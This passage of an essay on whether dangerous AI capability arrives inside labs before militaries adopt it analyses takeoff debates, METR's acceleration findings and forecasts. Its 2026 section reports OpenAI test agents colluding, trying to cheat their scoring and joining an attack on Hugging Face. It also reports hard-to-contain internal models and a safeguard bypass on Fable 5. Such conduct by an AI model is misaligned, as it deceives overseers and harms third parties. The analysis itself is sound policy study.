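Yudkowsky's main disagreement with Christiano, whom he debated in September 2021, is about whether weaker AI would change the world much at all. Yudkowsky accepted that a slightly worse system nearly always comes before a very powerful one, but denied that it would have only slightly less effect. He said that nobody ran a currency with 95% of Bitcoin's ideas and a tenth of its transactions a year before Bitcoin. He expected the world economy to keep growing at its usual rate until an AI suddenly killed everyone.

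Part of Yudkowsky's objection is that a small change in an AI's design can produce a big change in its ability. The other part is about institutions, and would apply even if ability improved smoothly. Scientists can design a vaccine in about a day, he said, and most of the remaining delay is bureaucratic, so an AI that designed one in an hour would save almost no time. MIRI, the research institute he co-founded, also records his prediction from the same period that governments won't prepare for AI or deal with it competently. On this view, armed forces would still be using old systems when dangerous AI appeared.

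The table uses the earlier inequality, L ≤ T − t, to test the part about institutions. It compares the imagined decade with a shorter gradual takeoff, in which a new generation arrives every eight months and generation 5 appears at month 40. The shorter takeoff is closer to what Christiano had in mind, since he expected even a slow takeoff to last only a few years. Each entry is the newest generation in use when generation 5 first works.

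| Use | Integration lag | 10-year takeoff | 40-month takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysis | 6 months | Generation 4 | Generation 4 |
| Planning | 1 year | Generation 4 | Generation 3 |
| Cyber operations | 18 months | Generation 4 | Generation 2 |
| Weapons | 3 years | Generation 3 | Generation 0 |

Progress is equally smooth in both columns, so Yudkowsky is right that smooth progress doesn't guarantee smooth adoption. If weapons took 12 years to field, as US auditors estimate for major programmes, they would contain none of these generations in either takeoff.

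His objection is much less convincing for software that runs on existing platforms, since even the Pentagon's late delivery of GPT-5.4 took months rather than years.

In the 40-month takeoff, officers would therefore use nearly current AI to assess what the enemy was doing and how to respond, while their weapons ran on software more than three years old. A misaligned system would then be more dangerous advising officers than controlling weapons.

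These results might not hold if Yudkowsky's technical point is right. As in the earlier comparison with a chain reaction, generation 5 might be so much more capable that years of practice with generation 4 would prepare militaries poorly for it.

### If adoption takes decades

Narayanan and Kapoor also expect institutions to adopt AI slowly, but they draw nearly the opposite conclusion about danger. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, and expect its effects to take decades. They expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes do the most harm. They looked at about 50 uses of software that makes decisions about people by predicting their behaviour, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most still relied on simple statistical methods that were decades old.

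*AI as Normal Technology* gives little weight to high user numbers. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours. A follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), adds the example of air traffic control, which still uses mid-20th-century technology although everyone can see the consequences of failing to modernise it. Like a military, air traffic control is a large organisation in which mistakes can kill people.

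Suppose militaries take 20 years to get AI into weapons. If AI companies went from generation 0 to generation 5 in ten years, dangerous capability would arrive before military integration, even though ten years is gradual by almost any definition.

Narayanan and Kapoor wouldn't call that laboratory-first danger, because they think AI's benefits and risks both come mainly from deployment. On this view, a model that stays inside a company can do little harm, however capable it is. It has to perform well on less important decisions before anyone lets it make important ones, and a system that misreads its instructions would fail at that stage. They say even self-improving AI wouldn't change their view, because the obstacles lie outside the AI and a better design can't remove them. If they are right, serious danger can't come before deployment, and slow deployment leaves plenty of time to deal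 with it.

Narayanan and Kapoor say their economic and safety arguments are largely separate, so a reader can consistently accept one and doubt the other. The attack on Hugging Face, which began in a test, is a reason to doubt the safety argument. Anyone who thinks adoption is slow but undeployed models can be dangerous should expect dangerous capability to appear in laboratories before militaries integrate AI.

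The case for slow adoption is also weaker for armed forces. Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their essay, and Sullivan quotes them as saying it has "unique dynamics". He thinks that competition, secrecy and other people bearing the costs remove most of the obstacles to fast adoption that Narayanan and Kapoor describe. His best examples are targeting software and small weapons in wartime, which provide little evidence of how quickly a navy could put new AI into its ships.

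In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that they had seen no examples of rapid AI adoption in tasks with serious consequences, and that the speed of adoption was important to watch. Less than a year later, the US military was using Claude in live operations.

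## What do current measurements and forecasts imply about the order?

The Pentagon took at least ten weeks to give its office staff GPT-5.4 and about seven months to replace Claude. Whether delays like these are long depends on how fast AI companies are improving their models, and most of the evidence on that is inside the companies. METR, which measures what AI models can do, saw some of that evidence at Anthropic between August and October 2026. After METR published its findings on 5 November, several forecasters said they expected very powerful AI much sooner than they had before.

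### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

A METR team equal to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR lacked unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems and unreleased models.

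METR wanted to know whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, and how much of any speed-up AI had caused. Its main public measure is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR compared the score's growth in two periods:

acceleration = monthly rise in AECI since October 2025 / monthly rise in AECI before October 2025

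It estimates this ratio at 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. In other words, Anthropic made about as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years before it (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Associated Press).

METR's overall judgement also draws on evidence it could not publish. It thinks Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on tasks clear enough for a computer to grade. It would not be surprised if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3.

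The benchmark estimate depends on how METR analyses the data. Reasonable alternative analyses give values from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from every developer gives 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic may have understated its earlier progress, which would make the recent rise look too steep, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

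Much of the acceleration is invisible from outside the AI companies. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that someone who looked only at released models could see steady progress with a single jump, at Anthropic's Mythos. The scores of Anthropic's internal models rule out that interpretation, and adding the most recent scores raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. A defence official who judges the pace of AI by released models would therefore underestimate it.

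METR guesses that AI is responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. Other causes probably mattered more in late 2025, when progress first picked up. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation, and it saw no significant bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year.

METR found, however, that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model. Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" that suggested this might change soon.

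### The missing evidence

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not already public, and it said the information could help other companies develop AI faster. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, details of possible bottlenecks and forecasts for a future model.

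Readers can therefore see the benchmark estimates, but have to trust METR on the 80% figure and the absence of bottlenecks. This is a serious gap for anyone estimating takeoff speed, because the benchmarks describe the past year, and the evidence Anthropic removed has more bearing on whether progress will keep accelerating.

There are some reasons to doubt METR's independence. Bot Mutiny reports that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. Midway through the work, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety.

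In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold by then. It also found that Anthropic's public risk report understated how much progress was accelerating. This finding was awkward for Anthropic because its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for slower progress in September, but investors may have welcomed the acceleration, since the company was about to sell shares to the public.

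### Why a doubling is more than it seems

If AI has doubled the pace of a company's progress, it must have made the company's researchers much more than twice as fast. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates by how much. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence.

Cotra starts from the idea that a model's capability depends on algorithms multiplied by training compute. Suppose algorithms used to contribute growth of *a* a year and compute contributed *c*. If total growth doubles while compute grows at its old rate, algorithms have to supply 2(a + c) − c, which is 2a + c. Their own speed-up is then

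(2a + c) / a = 2 + c/a

If algorithms previously supplied half to two-thirds of the growth, this comes to between 2.5 and 3. Cotra uses a wider range of 2 to 3 because she is unsure how large the total speed-up is and how much of it AI caused.

Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and experiments matter about equally, progress in algorithms grows with the square root of labour, so making progress two to three times faster requires labour to speed up about four to nine times. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which raises the speed-up needed to keep progress at its new pace. Cotra's rough guess is that labour would have to speed up ten times today, equivalent to giving each researcher ten days of work per calendar day.

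Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, which fits well. But people are poor judges of how much AI helps them. Technical workers in a survey METR (2026) published in May reported a median threefold gain in speed, but only a 1.4- to 2-fold gain in the value of their work. METR suspected that even those figures were too high.

Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher, was also doubtful earlier in the year, after Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain in productivity. He wrote in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that AI was very unlikely to be as useful as having everyone work four times faster at everything. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up overall progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. METR's finding is more persuasive because it mostly surprised the people who had studied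 the question closely, including METR's own staff.

### How the AI Futures Project moved to 2027

The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, both lengthened and shortened its forecasts during 2026. When it graded the scenario's predictions for 2025, it found that AI was progressing at about 65% of the predicted pace. By August 2026 the figure had risen to between 70% and 90%, according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026).

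In August the three forecasters still disagreed widely about when the Automated Coder, an AI that could replace a leading company's programmers, would arrive. Daniel Kokotajlo's median date was November 2027, Brendan Halstead's was January 2029 and Eli Lifland's was January 2030. Lifland gave a 10% chance that it would arrive after October 2070.

One of their methods is simple enough to do by hand. It assumes that the extra speed programmers get from AI, beyond working without it, doubles at a constant rate. Kokotajlo estimated that AI made them twice as fast in August, that the extra part doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would make them 20 times as fast. The extra part then has to grow from 1 to 19:

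log₂(19) × 5 months ≈ 21 months

This gives a date of May 2028. If the extra speed doubled every 3.5 months, as some of Anthropic's survey data implied, the date would be November 2027.

Five days after METR's report came out, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times faster. That is roughly 80% of the extra speed in METR's benchmark estimate (1 + 0.8 × 0.9). In August, even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. The new estimate put AI's contribution to research five months ahead of *AI 2027*.

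The group now focuses on the Superhuman AI Researcher, an AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers without AI. All the forecasters think it will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028.

They used several methods to date the Superhuman AI Researcher:

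| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Run the group's full model and keep only the futures that match METR's estimate for November | February 2027 |
| Extend recent gains in AI's research judgement in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the trend in how much faster AI makes software research for each benchmark point | July or December 2027 |
| Extend the rise in the share of Anthropic's research that AI does | Late 2027 |
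| Extend staff reports of how much AI speeds them up | Mid-2028 |

The agreement between the methods is weaker evidence than it seems, because nearly all of them use data from Anthropic or METR's assessment of it. If Anthropic is unusual, or its staff exaggerate, several of the dates are wrong for the same reason. The earliest date is the least reliable. The model behind it gave present conditions less than a 4% chance, so the model may be flawed, and keeping only the runs that happen to fit does not fix that. When the forecasters also required the runs to match a smaller speed-up in May, the date moved later.

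Lifland's forecast moved furthest. In August he thought an Automated Coder would probably not arrive until 2030, but in November he expected something more capable in 2027. A forecast that moves by more than two years in three months could move back again. Thomas Kwa's simpler model, from METR, had predicted 99% automation of AI research around 2032.

### Four other forecasts

Cotra points out that if faster progress keeps producing still faster progress, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. She is extending a trend rather than giving her own odds. She also thinks Anthropic has passed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration", which requires AI to have plausibly doubled the pace of progress. Anthropic had told prospective investors that it might reach this threshold imminently.

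Paul Christiano told Patel there was about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if companies did not slow down. He put the risk of an AI takeover during that year nearer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly higher than 10% if developers went ahead at full speed without precautions. Dividing 10% by a third does not give the probability that superintelligence would take over, because the one in three assumes that nobody slows down, while the 10% allows for the possibility that somebody does.

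The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030. He imagines a model called something like GPT-7 or GPT-8 becoming good enough at AI research to make as much progress in one year as there was between GPT-3 in 2020 and GPT-6 in 2026, or about six years' worth (*Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel 2026). His date is later than the AI Futures Project's, but the takeoff he imagines is still very fast.

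Ege Erdil, who debated Kokotajlo about how quickly AI would build a robot economy, is much more cautious. He expects full automation around 2040, with roughly a 20% chance of it before 2029.

Other forecasts fall in between. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) gives a somewhat below 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, though he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He also warns that people often use the same name for different events when they make forecasts. AI that can do research would arrive before AI that can do everything, and the point when people can no longer change what happens may come at a different time from either.

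### Reasons for doubt

Slowing revenue growth is one reason to doubt that AI is improving so fast. According to *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd, 2026), the revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2 times in 2024 and 4.7 times in 2025. In early 2026 it was growing at a rate of eight times a year. By November growth had slowed, and Patel asked Christiano how that could happen if the pace of AI progress had doubled. Customers ought to pay more for models that are improving twice as fast.

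Slow sales have several possible explanations. Todd notes that competition from free models can push prices well below what AI is worth to the buyer. Businesses also take time to find uses for a new model, and chips that an AI company uses for its own research cannot serve customers. These explanations are plausible but hard for outsiders to test, and slow sales remain some evidence against the most dramatic claims.

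Slow sales are not reassuring for armed forces, though, because models may be improving quickly inside companies while customers struggle to use them. That pattern puts dangerous capability ahead of military integration. Slow sales can therefore make an early date less likely while making it more likely that, if the early date is right, laboratories will reach dangerous capability before militaries integrate AI.

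Another doubt is whether success on benchmarks carries over to ordinary work. METR's main finding concerns tasks with clear answers, and METR says the link to broader real-world ability is uncertain. Anthropic's models are also nearing the maximum score on many of its benchmarks. Two weeks later, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that abilities relevant to AI research were becoming harder to measure even in public models.

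A reader who uses AI every day at work told Patel that he saw nothing like the progress Patel described. Patel largely accepts this. He thinks current models are worse than people at almost everything, and says that GPT-6 can solve some of the most famous problems in mathematics but cannot edit his videos. He argues that AI only has to become good at AI research, where a computer can check many of the results. Better research would then produce models that are good at everything else.

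Cindy Wu, another critic, replied that checking results is the easy part, and that most of the work in building general AI is turning vague goals into measures that a model can't cheat on. Patel answers that good measures already exist, such as how well a model predicts unseen text or how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game. He also helped fund a study of models' initial training from 2019 to 2026, which found that better data explained more of the improvement than better model designs. Most of the better data came from filtering text and generating artificial examples, which AI researchers can do without expertise in other fields.

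Patel's answer is fairly convincing for the kind of training he studied, but weaker for abilities that nobody has found a good way to measure, such as judgement in a crisis. An AI that improved faster at tasks that are easy to measure would be a particular problem for armed forces. It might speed up a laboratory's research for years before it was much use to a military headquarters. Meanwhile, because a computer can easily check whether a break-in has succeeded, the AI could become very good at hacking, and so at escaping.

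Some critics accept that progress has doubled but question the cause. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that once AI made researchers faster, Anthropic had a strong incentive to give them more computing power for experiments. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but that leaves open whether computing power for research grew faster. Tadepalli uses an equation of Greenblatt's:

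software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

If labour and research compute both double, progress doubles. If only labour doubles, progress rises by a factor of 2^0.55, or about 1.46, which is 46% of the increase from doubling both. Tadepalli concludes that AI's share of Anthropic's acceleration is less than half, rather than 80%.

He infers the extra computing power partly from Anthropic's incentives, so his estimate is no more certain than METR's. If he is right, the past year's progress was just as fast, but progress over the next few years would depend more on new chips, which arrive slowly.

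### Early dates and fast takeoffs

In *Updates from METR report*, Tom Davidson (2026) treats METR's findings as strong evidence that AI will soon fully automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating until it produces superintelligence. This distinction matters more for the order than any of the dates above.

Davidson now thinks the step in the feedback loop from better models to more research labour is much stronger, because better models have supplied far more labour than he expected. He has changed his mind only slightly about whether extra labour helps when computing power stays the same. METR's result is evidence against the extreme view that it barely helps, but a single doubling can't test the view he finds more plausible, that a shortage of computing power limits the speed-up to several times today's pace.

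Some methods may also work only in larger models. If so, researchers would run out of new ideas to try unless their company kept building bigger models. Davidson concludes that an intelligence explosion "could still go either way", and he is less confident that one will happen than the AI Futures Project seems to be.

In August the AI Futures Project changed its forecasting model to include the time companies need to train an AI model before they can benefit from better software, which made very fast takeoffs less likely. In November, however, METR's findings made early dates more likely in the forecast.

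### Turning dates into orders

Predicting the order requires both a forecast of when dangerous capability will arrive and an estimate of a military's lag, the time it needs to build a new model into its operations. If dangerous capability arrives on date *T*, a military with lag *L* can by then be using only models that existed by *T* − *L*. Suppose *T* is July 2027, the earlier of the dates from the straight-line extrapolation of AI's research judgement. A military with a 12-month lag could then be using only models that existed by July 2026. If *T* is 2040, it could be using models from 2039.

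These dates are based on the assumption that a Superhuman AI Researcher would be the first dangerous system. *T* would be earlier if a model could escape before it could run a laboratory's research, and later if escaping turned out to be harder.

Knowing a model's age is not enough, because a year-old model is further behind when progress is fast. Suppose that new generations came six months apart at the old pace, as in the earlier example, and that faster progress shortens the gaps in proportion. METR's estimates then give these gaps:

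| Pace compared with before October 2025 | Gap between generations |
|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 5.5 months |
| 1.4 times | 4.3 months |
| 1.9 times | 3.2 months |
| 3 times | 2 months |

At every pace considered here, a military that takes one month to field a model has each generation in use before the next arrives, and one that takes seven months does not. METR's uncertainty matters most for a military that takes about four months, which would keep up at 1.4 times the old pace but not at 1.9 times.

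The next table applies the same reasoning to the forecasts. Three months is about the shortest plausible lag for ChatGPT on the Pentagon's office platform, 12 months is a reasonable guess for deeper integration, and 12 years is the average for major weapons programmes. Where a forecaster gave only a year or a range, the exact date is illustrative.

| Forecast | Dangerous capability | Lag | Newest model in use | Resulting order |
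|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | July 2027 | 3 months | April 2027 | Mixed |
| AI Futures Project | July 2027 | 12 months | July 2026 | Laboratory first |
| Cotra's extrapolation, or Christiano's one in three | November 2027 | 12 months | November 2026 | Laboratory first |
| Patel | January 2030 | 3 months | October 2029 | Mostly laboratory first |
| Patel | January 2030 | 12 months | January 2029 | Laboratory first |
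| Erdil | 2040 | 3 months | 2039 or 2040 | Military first |
| Erdil | 2040 | 12 months | 2039 | Military first if generations are at least a year apart |
| Erdil | 2040 | 12 years | 2028 | Laboratory first |

The result for July 2027 is mixed only by a narrow margin. At 1.9 times the old pace, a three-month lag just fits into the gap between generations. If progress accelerates even slightly more before July, the lag will be longer than the gap, and office staff will start to fall behind as well.

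Under Patel's forecast, militaries have two and a half more years than under the July 2027 date, but they are further behind when the threshold is reached. If the year in which he forecasts six years of progress comes just before the threshold, a military with a 12-month lag would be as far behind as one that had GPT-3 when a company had GPT-6. Even a three-month lag would put it behind by what used to be about 18 months of progress.

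Erdil's forecast produces the clearest military-first order, but only for software and for weapons whose AI is easy to replace.

### Which disagreements matter

Whether AI automates research in early 2027 or mid-2028 hardly changes the order. With a 12-month lag, deeply integrated military systems would then be using models from early 2026 or mid-2027, and several newer generations would exist in either case if progress continued at its present pace. Another year would help mainly if the Pentagon used it to shorten the lag.

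Whether AI progress keeps accelerating, the question Davidson raises, can determine whether military integration or dangerous capability comes first. At four times the old pace, new generations of models would arrive six weeks apart. A military with a one-month lag in adopting them would keep up if a shortage of computing power held progress at that pace, but not if progress kept accelerating. Tadepalli's disagreement with METR also bears on how fast progress will accelerate. If extra research chips caused half of the acceleration so far, the gaps between generations will probably shrink more slowly from here.

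Erdil and Patel differ by a decade about when superintelligence will arrive, but their disagreement about how fast AI will progress in the year before then matters more to the order. Even if superintelligence arrived in 2040, after a year like the one Patel describes, a military with a 12-month lag would be behind by as much progress as previously took six years. Erdil's forecast puts military integration before dangerous capability only because he expects progress to be gradual.

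Christiano's estimate of takeover risk has no effect on the order. Two people who put the risk at 1% and 10% could agree exactly about which models armed forces would have when the first dangerous system appeared, though they would disagree about how much that mattered.

Christiano's and Erdil's probabilities are also closer together than their headline dates. If a model first works in December 2026 and takes a year to integrate, Christiano's odds imply about a one in three chance that superintelligence arrives before integration is finished, assuming companies don't slow down. Erdil's odds are much more cautious, but they still imply about a one in five chance of full automation before 2029. Even a defence ministry that agreed with him would therefore have reason to plan for laboratories reaching dangerous capability before military integration is complete.

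## Which came first in 2026, and can governments change the order?

Forecasters disagree by more than a decade about when dangerous capability will arrive, but the events of 2026 offer some evidence about whether military integration will come first. In April, an intelligence agency inside the US defence department was reportedly using a model that the public couldn't buy. In July, OpenAI lost control of some of its own AI agents for several days, while most Pentagon staff were still waiting for ChatGPT. The US government also tried several ways of deciding who gets new models and when, and these decisions can lengthen or shorten the integration lag.

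### Mythos and the NSA

In early April, Anthropic gave a few partners a preview of Mythos, its model for finding and exploiting software flaws, through a programme called Project Glasswing. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that Anthropic limited access to about 40 organisations because it thought the model's hacking abilities were too dangerous for a wider release. Anthropic named only 12 of them. Two sources told Axios that the National Security Agency (NSA), part of the defence department, was using Mythos, and one said other parts of the department were too. British intelligence staff had access through the UK's AI Security Institute.

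Axios published this on 19 April, about two weeks after Anthropic unveiled the preview. Pentagon office staff waited at least ten weeks for GPT-5.4. The NSA had an easier job, since a small team of experts can start testing a model without first building a service for three million people.

The NSA, a military agency, also seems to have gone from defensive scanning to planning attacks with Mythos in about two months. *Anthropic’s Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning* (Curry, 2026) summarises a Financial Times report from June. According to that report, the agency started by scanning its own systems, then looked for flaws in Microsoft's, and was now exploring offensive operations. Anthropic's engineers were helping officials build applications. It was unclear whether the NSA had used Mythos in a live operation, and most of this account comes from anonymous sources.

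The public could not use a model of this kind until Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, so the NSA had access at least seven weeks before ordinary customers. The NSA still got access later than Anthropic, which must have had Mythos working before April.

Some officials were uneasy about the technology their own department was using. In early June, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said he was concerned about the "cyber weapons" companies were releasing, such as Mythos, according to *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation* (Stassis, 2026).

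### The break-in at Hugging Face

The most serious known incident of 2026 began in the second week of July, when OpenAI tested tens of thousands of agents on a set of hacking problems, some of which were impossible. The agents were supposed to work separately, but METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them contacted each other and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 then joined an attack on Hugging Face, the platform for sharing AI models.

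Nobody had told the agents to take part in the attack. Their main aim was apparently to learn how the test was scored so that they could cheat on it. METR found that agents recognised the attack was outside their task and joined in anyway, partly because they were generally inclined to help their peers.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the main model involved was an internal research model that the company never intended to release. It was similar in scale to a version of GPT-5.6, OpenAI's newest commercial model at the time. Agents running that version of GPT-5.6 played a smaller role. The agents obtained some private data from Hugging Face and gained access to parts of OpenAI's research network. OpenAI says its customers' data and its products were unaffected.

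OpenAI was slow to understand what its agents were doing. They had started leaving each other unauthorised messages during training on 12 May, and one OpenAI team noticed some of this activity later that month. But the leaders who dealt with a related outage in early July didn't realise how significant it was, and testing resumed. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken into its systems. OpenAI connected the break-in to its own agents on 20 July, almost ten weeks after the first message.

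In the earlier example, where progress runs at four times the old pace, a new generation arrives every six weeks. A company that took ten weeks to recognise a problem with one generation would already have built the next, and might have used the misbehaving model to help build it.

Staff could still shut the agents down once they knew about them, so OpenAI's loss of control was temporary. METR did not investigate whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances. OpenAI chose which dates METR could examine, and OpenAI could redact non-public information, although METR says OpenAI gave it broad access to the agents' records.

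### Stronger models inside the companies

By November, the concern had spread to unreleased models. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, interviewed more than two dozen people familiar with debates at Anthropic and OpenAI. They said both companies had internal models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed these models could be released safely. In internal tests, the models had been difficult or even impossible to contain or control. Some sources thought researchers could fix this, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

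The models' results show some of their power. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had gone unsolved for more than 150 years. The evidence about control is weaker, because it comes from unnamed people describing tests that outsiders can't examine. Even so, neither company denied the account in the replies Mills quotes. OpenAI said that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might hold models back even when that was costly.

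One option under discussion is to keep the best models for internal use only. Armed forces would then have no ordinary way to buy them, and the integration lag for those models could last indefinitely.

### Comparing the dates

| 2026 | Inside AI companies | In armed forces and intelligence agencies |
|---|---|---|
| January to March | Anthropic has Claude models on sale and Mythos in development | The US military uses Claude in live operations |
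| April | Anthropic previews Mythos to about 40 organisations | The NSA is reportedly using it by 19 April |
| July | OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's office platform, still offers only Gemini |
| August | OpenAI is already selling GPT-5.6 | Pentagon office staff get GPT-5.4 |
| November | Both companies reportedly have much stronger internal models | Any use of those models is unknown |

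The closest thing to a loss of control in 2026 therefore happened inside a company, with a model that no armed force is known to have used. The military was already relying on earlier models, in some cases for combat. The order was mixed. Office staff lagged behind the best available model and weapons lagged much further, but the NSA's hackers had something close to it.

The gap was also smaller than the word "internal" suggests. The model behind most of the attack was about as large as one OpenAI was selling, and the Pentagon expected to add GPT-5.6 to its office platform soon after August. The agents behaved as they did partly because they were running with reduced safeguards, which OpenAI uses to test what its models can do. A military hacking unit might also want fewer safeguards, because it needs a model that will carry out attacks.

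However, one serious incident can't establish a pattern. The harm was limited, so the model probably didn't have dangerous capability in the full sense, which is the ability to cause a catastrophe. The comparison with military use is therefore better evidence of where warning signs appear than of where a catastrophe would begin.

Secrecy also biases the evidence towards companies. The attack became public partly because the agents broke into another company, which announced it. If a military model had misbehaved on a classified network, outsiders might never have heard about it. Suppose armed forces would keep 90% of such incidents secret. The absence of a public report would then have a probability of 90% if there had been one incident and 100% if there had been none. It would favour "none" by a factor of only

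1 / 0.9 ≈ 1.1

which is almost no evidence at all.

A single year also cannot test whether takeoff speed decides the order, because the test would require comparing a fast takeoff with a gradual one. METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled, which puts 2026 somewhere between steady improvement and an intelligence explosion. The argument predicts a mixed order for such a year, but a mixed order would also be unsurprising if armed forces simply adopted hacking software faster than other software.

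### Thirty days of early access

A government can change which comes first by shortening or lengthening its military's lag, or by changing how soon companies develop the dangerous model. President Trump's executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, mainly affects the lag. It invites companies to give the government access to powerful models for up to 30 days before they release them to "other trusted partners". Those partners can get a model weeks before the public, as they did with Mythos, so the government could have access well over a month before ordinary customers.

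Early access lets the military start fielding each model sooner. The earlier example, in which a company held each model back for three months and the military then needed one month to field it, gives a rough idea of how much this would help. The table shows the newest generation the military would have in the field when generation 5, the dangerous one, first works.

| Government access | Total lag | Gradual takeoff (30 months) | Fast takeoff (11.6 months) |
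|---|---|---|---|
| On release | 4 months | Generation 4 | Generation 1 |
| 30 days before release | 3 months | Generation 4 | Generation 1 |
| 90 days before release | 1 month | Generation 4 | Generation 3 |

The 30-day window makes no difference in either takeoff. In the gradual takeoff, the military is already only one generation behind, and in the fast takeoff, it would field generation 2 about 11 days too late. A 90-day window would have brought it two generations closer in the fast takeoff. The administration originally considered 90 days, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. The White House postponed a signing ceremony planned for 21 May over concerns that the order could make American companies less competitive, and the final version had the 30-day window.

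Even the table is generous, because it assumes the military may start fielding a model as soon as officials can see it. But the order is mostly about security, and it allows limits on how the government uses a model before release. The NSA is the most likely exception, because its director decides which models the order covers, based on classified tests of their hacking ability, and the agency has already shown it can put such a model to use quickly.

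The order's coverage has larger gaps. A model that was excellent at AI research but mediocre at hacking might not qualify, even though it could start an intelligence explosion. The access period also counts back from a planned release. OpenAI had no plan to release the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, so the 30 days would never have begun. Companies can ask the government to assess a model during development, but the order doesn't require them to.

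The arrangement has been less voluntary in practice. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reports that in late June OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved customers after the government asked it to. In July, two people told CNBC that the administration was now dictating who could use the newest models, but a White House official denied that the administration approved releases, according to ChinaTechNews' *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026).

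Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* says officials reportedly finished the access framework in early August but kept it private. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) adds that it is unclear which models the framework covers or whether it stops companies from sharing them with foreign governments. If it does stop them, American agencies could get new models sooner while allied armed forces wait longer.

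### Nineteen days without Fable

The government can also cut off access to a model. On 12 June, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the Commerce Department sent the company an export control order barring all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using either model. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had to switch both models off for every customer to comply, because it could not quickly check who was a foreign national.

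Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has stronger safeguards and Mythos 5 was only for trusted partners. Officials had learned that researchers at Amazon could get around some of Fable's safeguards and make it find software flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says weaker models could find the same flaws, and that a new filter blocks the technique more than 99% of the time. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, though it says government testers also thought the safeguards were very strong.

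Some federal agencies regained access before the full 19 days had passed. On 26 June, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 US companies and agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Other users of the two models had to wait until at least 1 July, and Anthropic was still negotiating access for some foreign partners when the controls ended. The order did not cover older Anthropic models, so the NSA may have been able to keep using the Mythos preview throughout.

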